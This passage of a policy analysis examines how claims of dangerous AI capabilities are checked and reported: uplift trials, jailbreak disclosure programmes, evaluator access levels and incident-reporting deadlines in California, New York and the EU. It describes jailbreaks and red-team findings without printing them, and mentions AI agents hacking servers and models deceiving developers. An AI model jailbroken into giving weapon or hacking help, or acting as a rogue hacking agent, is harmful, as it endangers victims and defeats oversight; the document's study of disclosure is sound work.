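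Romero-Severson and colleagues think this whole approach is wrong for uplift studies. They expect real studies to be too small to have enough statistical power, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail what people do at each step and which mistakes they make. In their early tests, for example, a version of ChatGPT with video and voice kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have. They suggest that models could refuse to give instructions for specific laboratory equipment, which might hinder a malicious novice.

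Studying ten people can teach researchers a lot about how AI helps or misleads. Hong and colleagues also benefited from this kind of detail in their trial. They tracked each step and found that the AI group got further at 21 of 22 points, which the final success rates did not show. But differences between people are a reason to recruit more of them rather than give up on measurement, and the trial with 153 people shows that larger studies are possible.

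Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that nobody currently uses these studies for a simple yes-or-no decision. That is hard to reconcile with what developers do. Anthropic had to decide whether to put Opus 4 behind stronger safeguards, and Amazon fixed its model because a trial result had crossed a threshold. Such decisions require an estimate of how much the model helps, with an interval that reflects the real uncertainty, even if it is wide, and a description of what went wrong in the lab can't provide that.

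### Slow evidence about fast models

Even a well-designed trial soon goes out of date. The eight-week trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, seven weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that in medicine, where such trials are routine, the median randomised trial of a language model tested one released 21 months earlier.

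Models may also change during a trial. Hong and colleagues gave participants GPT-5 when it came out partway through, so their result covers a changing set of models. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed that the same model had begun refusing more requests. Repeating a trial on a newer model is far harder than rerunning a benchmark because it requires recruiting new people.

A null result in novices is weak evidence about people with more training. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask better questions and spot wrong answers, and "Artificial intelligence and biosecurity" suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with more expertise, reasoning that they can already plan an attack without AI. That is probably true of some specialists, but a trained biologist who lacks one technique may be the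 person a model could help most.

A trial also covers only one route to harm and mainly measures how the average person performs. If none of 200 participants succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, and one success could be enough to cause a pandemic.

Human trials have many weaknesses, but tests of the model alone can mislead badly. According to Zhang and colleagues, a leading model had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Novices with AI still did not do well in the laboratory. Ho and Berg observe that question-and-answer tests can't satisfy sceptics who think hands-on skill is the main obstacle, and that physical trials probably could do more to persuade them. They note that such trials can overstate the danger, since a substitute task may be too simple, or understate it, since a real attacker may have more time and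 determination than a volunteer.

Their suggestion of running larger trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, seems the best compromise. When someone claims that a new model helps novices make a pathogen, an assessor could then start from a recent trial and ask what has changed since. Vaccaro and colleagues would go further and predict uplift from benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to past trials. For now, the predictions would be little better than guesses, because there are so few trials and their tasks and scoring rules differ so much.

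No new human trial can be ready within days of a claim, let alone within a legal reporting deadline. An assessor who insisted on one would in effect dismiss every early warning about biology. The claimant can report what the model produced and what an expert thinks of it, but without a human trial they don't know how much it would help a novice.

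## Who checks outside claims, and with what access

The researcher who got Q to write an exploit for the file server can report the flaw in the server program to its maintainers, or to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. There is no such established route for the claim about Q. It normally goes to Q's developer, which has to acknowledge it, reproduce it, rate its severity, warn other developers whose models may do the same, fix what it can and agree with the researcher on publication. The claim can stall at any of these steps.

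### From submission to publication

Some AI companies give outsiders no public way to report a finding. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, and 36% had no public reporting channel. Only 8% of the companies that provide the models themselves lacked one. Even where a channel exists, the policy may exclude the finding: of 11 mentions of jailbreaks in the policies, only three treated them as eligible.

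In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave (2026) report from experience that in August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google relies on buttons inside its products instead. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not describe the method that produced it, and they got no acknowledgement.

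Even a good channel for reporting jailbreaks may not suit a capability claim. If Q wrote the exploit in response to a plain request, nobody bypassed a safeguard. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March and offered to consider findings outside its listed categories if they created a direct path to user harm and had a discrete fix. A new capability may not have such a fix, because addressing it could require retraining the model or blocking a whole class of requests.

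A finder who submits a claim may get no substantive reply. Under its May 2026 bounty terms, Anthropic promises to acknowledge submissions within three business days. But the programme excludes jailbreaks, which finders are asked to email to a separate address, and the terms don't make clear whether the promise covers those emails. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included partly redacted instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response. xAI may have fixed the problem without telling him, but he had no way of knowing.

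To reproduce a result, a developer needs to know the exact model version and whether the finder used the website, a programming interface or another company's product. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that most ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text. Rare successes are at particular risk of being dismissed. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, for example, accepts a hijacking of a user's agent only if it works at least half the time. That may be sensible for deciding which reports to pay for, but a similar rule for capabilities would have excluded Heelan's results with o3.

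Developers then grade the severity themselves. Anthropic's bounty terms give the company "sole discretion" to decide whether a vulnerability exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that finders often can't see the grading rubric, and that a finding rated top-severity at one company may be rated minor at another. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* describes a separate dispute around that model's launch, in which a researcher published a claimed jailbreak and Anthropic denied that it defeated the model's safety systems. Outsiders could not settle the matter because neither side had fully disclosed the technical details.

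Other developers may never hear of the finding. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so the finder has to notify each company. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) can make that difficult. The NDA in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether a participant may report the same jailbreak elsewhere. Anthropic's ordinary bounty terms explicitly allow participants to report similar flaws to other organisations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an arrangement for its members to share such information, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to publish how much they use it.

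A developer can take as long as it likes to fix a flaw. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a target of disclosure within seven days when Anthropic finds a flaw in someone else's software that attackers are already exploiting, with up to seven more if the maintainer is working on a fix. Anthropic's bounty terms promise prompt action but set no deadline for its own repairs. Safeguards may be harder to fix than ordinary software, but someone who finds a flaw in them has the same reason to want a deadline.

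### Why developers restrict reports

The best argument for confidentiality is that anyone who learns of a working jailbreak can use it until the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but it justifies only temporary silence. Anthropic's bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix. They would also let researchers notify governments and other affected developers.

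Anthropic's newer channel for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks that enable hacking has far fewer restrictions. Anyone can submit without an NDA, report the same technique to other companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, though the company pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the export controls, not to the severity of the risk. The kind of risk may also matter, because no fix makes pathogen instructions harmless, but withholding those instructions hardly requires hiding that the jailbreak existed.

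Companies give several reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of their bounty programmes. Piao and colleagues quote Google as saying that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that full mitigation may be infeasible. Meta says that testers can't consistently reproduce some findings, and OpenAI says that it can't fix some problems directly. In SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google adds that a reward programme is the wrong format for problems with a model's content. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information easily found with a search engine.

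OpenAI reasonably excludes trivial results, which add nothing to what people can already do. Google's point about the user's own session applies to a chatbot that insults someone who asked for an insult, but not to Q's exploit, which would harm the server's owner. The difficulty of a complete fix is also a weak reason to refuse reports, since Anthropic dealt with Amazon's technique in less than three weeks without making Fable 5 immune to jailbreaks in general.

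### Four possible checkers

| Checker | Access | Expertise | Speed | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full, including old versions and records | Knows the model best, but may lack specialists in the harm | Can start within hours | A true claim may cost it sales or a model |
| Government testing body | Whatever the developer grants, plus any secret intelligence | Strong in security testing | Hours to weeks | May have to defend its government's decisions |
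| Contracted evaluator | Whatever the contract allows | Experienced in eliciting capabilities | Days to weeks | Depends on developers for access and often for income |
| Independent coordinator | The finder's report and usually the public model | Strong in disclosing software flaws | Untested for capability claims | Little direct stake |

Anthropic retested the Amazon report within about a day, at a time when a favourable result might help restore access to its product. It has since promised that a team will watch its main jailbreak channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it says it will start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

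The closest example of a government check is CAISI's work on Fable 5's safeguards. CAISI was independent of Anthropic and had the access and skill to contradict it, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the disputed order. AISI, the British institute, was more detached when it tested GPT-5.6. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), it found universal jailbreaks within hours, and OpenAI disclosed this in the model's system card on 9 July. However, AISI was searching for weaknesses itself, not checking someone else's claim.

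The evaluator FAR.AI works with developers before release. Gleave reports that developers listen to its findings but contest the severity, set the repair schedule and don't guarantee they will act. After release, a developer can also invite an expert, as Anthropic did with Moussouris. She told Lyons (2026), in *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*, that she was the only outside expert to have read Amazon's paper. Her judgement was valuable, but one reader chosen by the developer is a weak check on a finding that took two models offline.

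CERT/CC is the most developed candidate for an independent coordinator. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC's experts will review AI reports submitted through its disclosure platform, VINCE, and arrange disclosure with affected companies where warranted. They can also issue CVE numbers. There seems to be no published case yet of CERT/CC confirming or rejecting a claim that a model had a dangerous capability. Its experience with software will help it find everyone a flaw affects, but reproducing a result like Q's also takes computing power and the right version of the model.

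### How much access a checker needs

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access for outside evaluators:

- **AL1:** the evaluator can question the model and read its answers, with minimal information about how the developer built and tested it.
- **AL2:** the evaluator also gets some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, can train the model further, and receives substantial information.
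- **AL3:** the evaluator gets full access to the model's internal workings and comprehensive information about its training, tests and safeguards.

A tester can confirm that Q writes the exploit with AL1 access, provided the developer supplies the version and safeguards that the finder used. Charnock and colleagues stress that evaluators need continued access to a model after an update replaces it. Refuting the claim takes more than this, because if Q refuses or a filter blocks its answer, the tester learns little about what Q could do. A version without refusal training or filters would help, and Charnock and colleagues count it as a form of black-box access because the tester still sees only answers. Training Q further, which they place at AL2, gives a better estimate of the upper limit of its abilities, though it may also add abilities that the released Q lacks.

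Developers have security reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. A version of the model without safeguards could help a dishonest evaluator hack someone, token probabilities can reveal the model's architecture, and an evaluator who works for several companies may pass secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the model on the developer's servers, using temporary accounts, and allowing the most sensitive work only on site. These measures take staff time, which is scarce when a claim has just become public.

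Time also limits what evaluators can find. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A month is reasonable for exploring an unfamiliar model but too long for checking an urgent claim. A tester who only has to repeat one reported result should need far less time.

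In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of whole companies. AAL-1 is the peak of current practice. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Such audits would be too slow to settle a new claim about Q, but an auditor with access to company records and staff could find out when a report arrived and what the company did with it.

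### What exists and what is only proposed

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish rubrics that an outside expert could apply. A finder who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. Managers could override the expert only by signing off on the decision, and the company would include overrides in its published statistics. This would make persistent undergrading visible without requiring anyone to publish a dangerous prompt.

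For the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse that would accept reports all year and grade them by a common standard. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time, give developers a limited time to fix the problem, and then help finders publish. Participating developers would fund the rewards. This would spare finders much of the work, but the clearinghouse would need enough access to reproduce results, and its collection of unfixed jailbreaks would attract thieves. Gleave's organisation might also gain work from such a system, which is a reason to examine the details, but the complaints about NDAs rest on terms that anyone can check.

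Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) address the distribution problem with FLARE-AI, a reporting tool released on 1 July and described in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. A finder completes one form of up to 30 fields, six of them required, and chooses which developers, coordinators and databases should receive the report. FLARE-AI accepts hazards that have not yet caused harm, so a claim about Q would qualify. But it does not test whether a claim is true, and at launch it delivered reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a tool for coordination, not for filing the reports that regulators require.

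The US government launched its own clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026 (Steptoe, *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*). Gold Eagle handles software vulnerabilities and discloses them through VINCE, according to the legal alert *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. It could help repair the file server, but its stated job does not include judging Q.

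| Remedy | Status in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published severity rubric | Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale is an early draft, for hacking only |
| Open channel without an NDA | Operating for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
| Year-round biology bounty | Operating at OpenAI, by application and under an NDA |
| Independent appeal | Proposal |
| Clearinghouse for jailbreaks | Proposal; Gold Eagle operates for software flaws |
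| FLARE-AI | Public demonstration with limited delivery |
| Graded access and audits | Proposed scales; current practice reaches AAL-1 at best |

The biology bounty shows that developers can change quickly. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that it was making the temporary programme ongoing and doubling the top reward to $50,000, but it kept the NDA.

### When a developer officially knows

Suppose the finder emails Q's developer. An employee reads the message three days later, tries the prompt a few times without success and asks for more detail. Two weeks later a colleague reproduces the exploit, and grading its severity takes another two weeks. If a reporting deadline starts only when the developer confirms the claim, the developer has an extra month to report. This can happen without bad faith if the developer has too few people handling reports.

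Companies may also have a legal motive for delay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. They suggest this may explain why some reports get no reply, though they have no direct evidence that it explains xAI's silence. Fear of liability can also push a company to investigate, since ignoring a clear warning may look worse in court.

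An outside checker gives the developer less control over the date it is considered to have learned of a capability. If CERT/CC or a government institute receives the same report as the developer, it has a dated copy and, with enough access, can reproduce the result without waiting for the developer. The developer can then no longer credibly deny having received the report, though whether receiving it counts as knowledge depends on the law. FLARE-AI alone does not provide this protection, because by default it stores no reports centrally. A finder who wants proof of the date has to keep a copy and send the report to at least one recipient besides the developer.

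## How certain a developer must be under existing reporting rules

A reporting trigger is what a developer must know or believe before a rule requires it to notify an authority. Legislators usually define the trigger in a few words, such as "discovering" an incident or having a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred, and their choice of words can move a deadline by weeks.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and most provisions of an Illinois law signed in July 2026 take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a voluntary Code of Practice and use it to help show they comply with the AI Act.

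A separate and disputed legal question is whether a capability that has harmed nobody counts as an incident. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require death, injury or other harm, and the fourth concerns a model that deceives its own developer. *Section 1420 Definitions* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists the same four. An earlier New York text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, also covered some events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but an amending bill on the New York State Senate website repealed that text. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake to leave out events like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had opposed the law but has since asked California to strengthen it,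 according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also wants California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

For events that do count, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Discovering" a critical safety incident | 15 days |
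| New York, RAISE Act | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| EU code | Becoming aware of the model's involvement, probably including a reasonable suspicion of it | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |

### "Discovering" and "reasonable belief"

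SB 53 defines twelve terms but not "discovering." *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page where developers file reports with the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), doesn't explain the word either. A developer might count as discovering an incident when somebody credibly reports it, when its own staff have good evidence of it, or only when they have confirmed that it meets every part of the legal definition.

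The wording suggests that the reporting period starts late, because the developer must discover the incident itself and not just signs of one. Other parts of the reporting section, also at Counsel Stack, support an earlier start. A report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more afterwards may file an amended report, and it would have little to amend if it had to confirm everything first. The most natural reading therefore seems to be that the period starts when the developer has good evidence, even without proof, but a developer could defend a later date.

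The definition of catastrophic risk gives a developer another reason to wait before reporting. It excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general model such as Q). If Q had helped someone make a pathogen, the developer could argue that it had not discovered an incident until somebody had compared Q's answers with textbooks and published papers. The developer would not have to check rival models, because the exclusion doesn't count foundation models as sources. This makes the comparison quicker than the one in Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks, whose baseline includes rival models.

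New York's wording leaves less room for delay. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the 72-hour reporting period at a determination that an incident has occurred or when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has. Because the test is whether the facts would support that belief, a developer can't postpone the deadline by declining to conclude that an incident occurred.

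The word "or" leaves some doubt about whether a developer can choose the later of the two dates. If it could, the words about reasonable belief would hardly ever matter, since a determination normally comes after the facts that support it. The law's sponsor also reads it strictly. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a duty to report any time developers "reasonably believe" that an incident has occurred. Illinois avoids the problem by using only the reasonable-belief test, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains.

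California and New York both require faster reporting in emergencies. A developer that "discovers" that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York therefore applies its own clearer, lower standard to ordinary reports but California's vague word to urgent ones, which looks like a copying accident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor negotiated an amendment to the act with lawmakers, and the amended text follows California's closely. A court would probably not let a developer wait longer in an emergency than in an ordinary case, but a developer could use the text to argue for it.

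### The EU code and its neighbour

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets the reporting deadline according to the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The developer must report even if it only "suspect[s] with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm.

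However, each deadline runs from when developers "become aware of the involvement of their model". A developer can suspect that Q was involved without being aware that it was, so a lawyer could argue that a suspicion creates a duty to report but no deadline. The better reading is that each deadline runs from when the developer reasonably suspects its model was involved. The lawyer's reading would make the words about suspicion nearly useless, and signatories have agreed to interpret the code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

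A capability claim can trigger a different duty in the code even if nobody has been hurt. Before release, a developer gives the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report once it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined that justification. The code's examples include capabilities changing because the model has additional tools or more computing power, and evidence that the earlier risk assessment was materially inaccurate. Many discoveries made after release fit one of these descriptions.

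The deadline for this update is much looser. The developer should finish it within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for it, then give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. An update is "confirmed" when the developer's own managers approve it, so the developer largely controls when those five days begin.

A separate EU regime covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *Article 73* (2024) of the AI Act requires providers of these systems to report a serious incident to national market-surveillance authorities immediately after they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission has issued draft guidance on this regime (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to Taylor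 Wessing (2025), the draft says the deadlines start when the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it.

That is close to the code's wording, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines that match the code's, and its title could describe either regime. Q's developer would have duties under Article 73 only if it also supplied a high-risk system built on Q. The Commission's draft may suggest how officials think about causation, but it does not define "aware" for the code.

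### One attack, several clocks

Suppose it is 2027 and all these rules apply to Q's developer. Someone runs an agent built on Q without supervision, and it breaks into the file servers of a hospital group. The hospitals lose access to patient records, and the resulting delays in treatment seriously injure more than 50 people. The harm is public and large enough to count under every rule, but nobody knows that an agent built on Q caused it. The agent ran on another company's service, so the developer has no records of its own to check.

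On day 0 an outside researcher emails the developer an exploit recovered from one of the servers, with evidence that Q wrote it. On day 4 the developer's staff get Q to find the same flaw and crash a test server, but not to take control of it. On day 12 Q produces the whole exploit, which closely resembles the recovered one. A study comparing people with and without Q ends on day 120.

For each event, the table gives the last day for reporting if the reporting period starts with that event. It uses the EU code's five-day limit for a cybersecurity breach. If the disruption to the hospitals was also irreversible, the limit would be two days.

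| Event | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0: outside report | Day 15 | Day 3 | Day 5 |
| Day 4: partial repeat | Day 19 | Day 7 | Day 9 |
| Day 12: full repeat | Day 27 | Day 15 | Day 17 |
| Day 120: human study | Day 135 | Day 123 | Day 125 |

Day 0 depends on what the email contains. If it contains only the sentence "Your model hacked a hospital", it probably doesn't start any reporting clock. If it contains the exploit, the server's logs and a record linking the session to Q, the developer has arguably learned enough for a reasonable belief in New York and a reasonable suspicion under the EU code. In California, the developer could more easily argue that it had only received an allegation and had not yet discovered anything.

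By day 4 the developer has its own evidence as well as the researcher's, and it would struggle to deny that the New York and EU reporting deadlines had started to run. Whether California's had started is still arguable. If the attempts on day 4 had all failed, that would have been a poor reason to wait, because a few failures are weak evidence against an ability that appears in one run out of twenty. Facts that supported a reasonable belief on day 0 would usually still support it.

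After day 12, a developer that had not reported could justify waiting only by an extreme reading of "discovering", one that required it to rule out every other model first. Under that reading, a developer could almost never discover an incident that happened outside its own systems. The repeat does prove only that Q can write such an exploit, and another model may have written this one. In the Fable 5 dispute, for example, eight other models reproduced the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report.

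The EU code lists human uplift studies as one example of how to evaluate a model, but such a study takes months, and none of the incident-reporting deadlines depends on one. The definition of catastrophic risk requires that the model "materially contribute" to the harm. The developer might want an uplift study to argue that Q did not, because the attackers could have caused the harm without Q. It can make that argument in an amended report.

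The same facts could require a report by day 3 in New York and perhaps not until day 27 in California. A developer subject to both rules will probably prepare one report for the earlier date, since it would look odd to tell New York about an incident while assuring California that it had not yet discovered the incident.

If the researcher had found the exploit in a laboratory and nobody had used it, none of these deadlines would clearly apply. The EU duty to update the Model Report might well apply by day 12, but there is no fixed date for completing the update.

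### Incomplete first reports

An early deadline is easier to meet if the first report can be incomplete. Under the EU code, a developer can leave its root cause analysis out of the first report and record which other required information it lacks. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If Q's developer filed on day 5 and the incident stayed unresolved, it would have to send updates by days 33, 61, 89 and 117, all before the human study ended.

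California and New York allow amended reports but don't require them. If a developer learned on day 12 that its first report was badly wrong, the reporting sections would not expressly require it to correct the report. Neither law mentions withdrawing a report, though an amendment could presumably explain that Q was not involved after all.

Both states also exempt these reports from their public-records laws, so a mistaken report need not become public. Under the EU code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. These protections weaken the argument that a developer must be certain before it reports, but they don't remove it, because both states may share reports with other parts of government. Anthropic lost two models for more than two weeks after officials heard of a finding that nobody had fully tested.

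### Data breaches and side effects of drugs

Data-protection law defines more fully when an organisation knows something. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the regulator after it becomes "aware" of a personal data breach. Under the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 9/2022, an organisation is aware when it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a tip, it may investigate briefly before the 72 hours start, but it must begin promptly. It can supply further details in stages.

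In the guidelines' examples, an organisation that loses an unencrypted USB stick counts as aware when it realises the stick is gone, even if it can't tell whether anyone has read the data. If an outsider reports having received a customer's data by mistake and provides proof, the organisation is aware at once. If somebody forwards a suspicious email that suggests a leak, the organisation can investigate before it counts as aware.

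Under this standard, the email on day 0 might only start the short investigation, unless its evidence was already clear. The developer could become aware on day 4 and would almost certainly be aware by day 12, though 12 days is long for such an investigation.

The comparison with data breaches works less well for causation. An organisation can often learn from its own systems whether data leaked. Q's developer has to explain harm on somebody else's server, and even reproducing the harm exactly would show only that Q could have caused it, so reasonable certainty may come much later, or never. Reasonable certainty is also a higher standard than a reasonably likely suspicion, so using the data-breach meaning of "aware" in the AI code would undo part of what the code requires.

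Drug safety rules require much less certainty. Under the European Medicines Agency's guidance on good pharmacovigilance practices, a company has a valid case once it has an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected medicine and a suspected adverse reaction. If the reaction is serious, the company must report it within 15 days of any of its staff or contractors receiving this information. The company doesn't have to establish that the drug caused the reaction, and it can't withhold a doctor's report because it disagrees with the doctor. Under US rules, a report is similarly not an admission that the drug caused the reaction.

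For AI, the four elements might be a named researcher, an identified victim, a particular version of Q and a harmful event. The email on day 0 would supply all four, so the report would be due by day 15 whatever the developer's tests found. A claim that Q can write an exploit would fail this test if no attack had occurred, because there would be no victim. The drug rules are therefore a better model for reporting harm that has occurred than for reporting a newly discovered capability.

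Drug-safety reporting rules assume that individual reports are weak evidence. EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects, receives well over a million reports a year, and analysts look for patterns across them. Serious AI incidents have so far been too rare for this kind of analysis, and an official may act on a single report. Waiting before reporting is also more useful in AI, because a developer can rerun a model within hours, while a drug company generally cannot give the patient another dose to check whether the drug caused the reaction.

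### Choosing not to investigate

Suppose a manager at Q's developer reads the email on day 0 and tells the staff not to test its claim, so the partial repeat on day 4 and the full repeat on day 12 never happen. Whether this avoids the duty to report depends on whether the email alone was enough to trigger it.

The tactic is most promising in California because SB 53 has no express rule about what a developer should have known. US rules on breaches of health data treat a breach as discovered on the first day that the organisation knew of it or would have known of it with reasonable diligence, and California's legislature could have used similar words. California courts do sometimes take a broad view of discovery, and often count the time a person has to sue from the day the person had reason to suspect wrongdoing. But that rule exists to stop people from suing too late, and a court might not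 extend it to a developer's duty to report.

Courts can also treat deliberate blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A manager who forbids a test might meet both conditions, but a company with one overworked employee reading its inbox would not, because negligence isn't enough. Whether a court would apply this doctrine to SB 53 is uncertain.

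New York's standard makes the tactic riskier but doesn't rule it out. The clock starts when the developer learns the facts, even if it doesn't accept what they imply. A detailed email provides those facts, so refusing to run a test wouldn't stop the clock. Ignoring a vague email may still keep the clock from starting, because the reporting section doesn't require the developer to seek more information. The finder therefore has a practical reason to send full evidence in the first message.

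Ignoring a report may break other rules. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, New York can fine a large developer for failing to report an incident or for failing to follow its own published safety framework. The fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer whose framework promises to investigate credible reports could therefore be liable for ignoring one, even if it never learned enough to owe an incident report. These fines are small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the embarrassment may matter more. Illinois will also require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and an auditor might notice unanswered warnings.

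The EU code deals with the problem most directly. Signatories agree to look for information about serious incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They also agree to make it easy for users and other outsiders to report incidents, and to investigate causes and effects. A signatory that refused to open the researcher's email would be breaking these commitments even if the five-day reporting period hadn't started. However, the code sets no deadline for beginning an investigation, so it is harder to prove a breach when a developer is slow than when it does nothing.

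The researcher doesn't have to rely on the developer, because California and New York both let members of the public report a critical safety incident directly to the responsible state office. Each office must review the reports it receives from developers, but it is allowed, not required, to review those from the public.

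## How much evidence each duty should require

The reporting rules in California, New York and the EU deal mainly with harm that has already happened. If Q wrote its exploit in a laboratory and nobody has used it, developers and officials still have to decide how much evidence they need before acting on the claim. Some people think a credible suspicion is enough to report. Others would wait for someone to independently repeat the result, or for evidence that the model adds to the danger. Still others think the evidence required should depend on the consequences of acting, so that a private warning needs less than withdrawing the model.

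### Report on a credible suspicion

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien and colleagues make a detailed case for early reporting. A dual-use capability is one that people can use to cause harm or to defend against it. Under their proposal, anyone who found one would send the evidence to a coordinator, preferably an office of the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the important ones to "defenders", such as government agencies, AI companies and firms that make DNA to order. The defenders would check the claims, so most of the verification would come after the report.

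They illustrate this with an invented case. A developer discovers, partway through training, that a model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure, and tells the coordinator. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, verifies the result and alerts the National Security Council, and agencies use the model to find and repair flaws. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little. The case can't show that the system would work, but it shows the purpose of an early report, which is to give people time to repair their systems before others have the same capability.

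Defenders may also be better at testing a claim than the finder. A government can compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons, and in another scenario a military laboratory tests whether an AI tool's virus designs work. Some finders would commit a crime by checking their claim, for example if the only way to prove that a drug recipe works is to make the drug. If the law required verification before a report, some of the most dangerous claims might never reach anyone who could test them.

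Another reason Barton-Cooper and Gleave want fast reporting of jailbreaks is that a researcher who has no legitimate way to report a jailbreak may sell it on the black market or publish it in frustration.

The main weakness of early reporting is that many reports may be poor. O'Brien and colleagues assume that good evaluation methods exist or will be developed. Many of the experts they interviewed thought current definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Companies might then report too much, to avoid liability, or too little, if they doubted the law protected them.

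### Wait for an independent repeat

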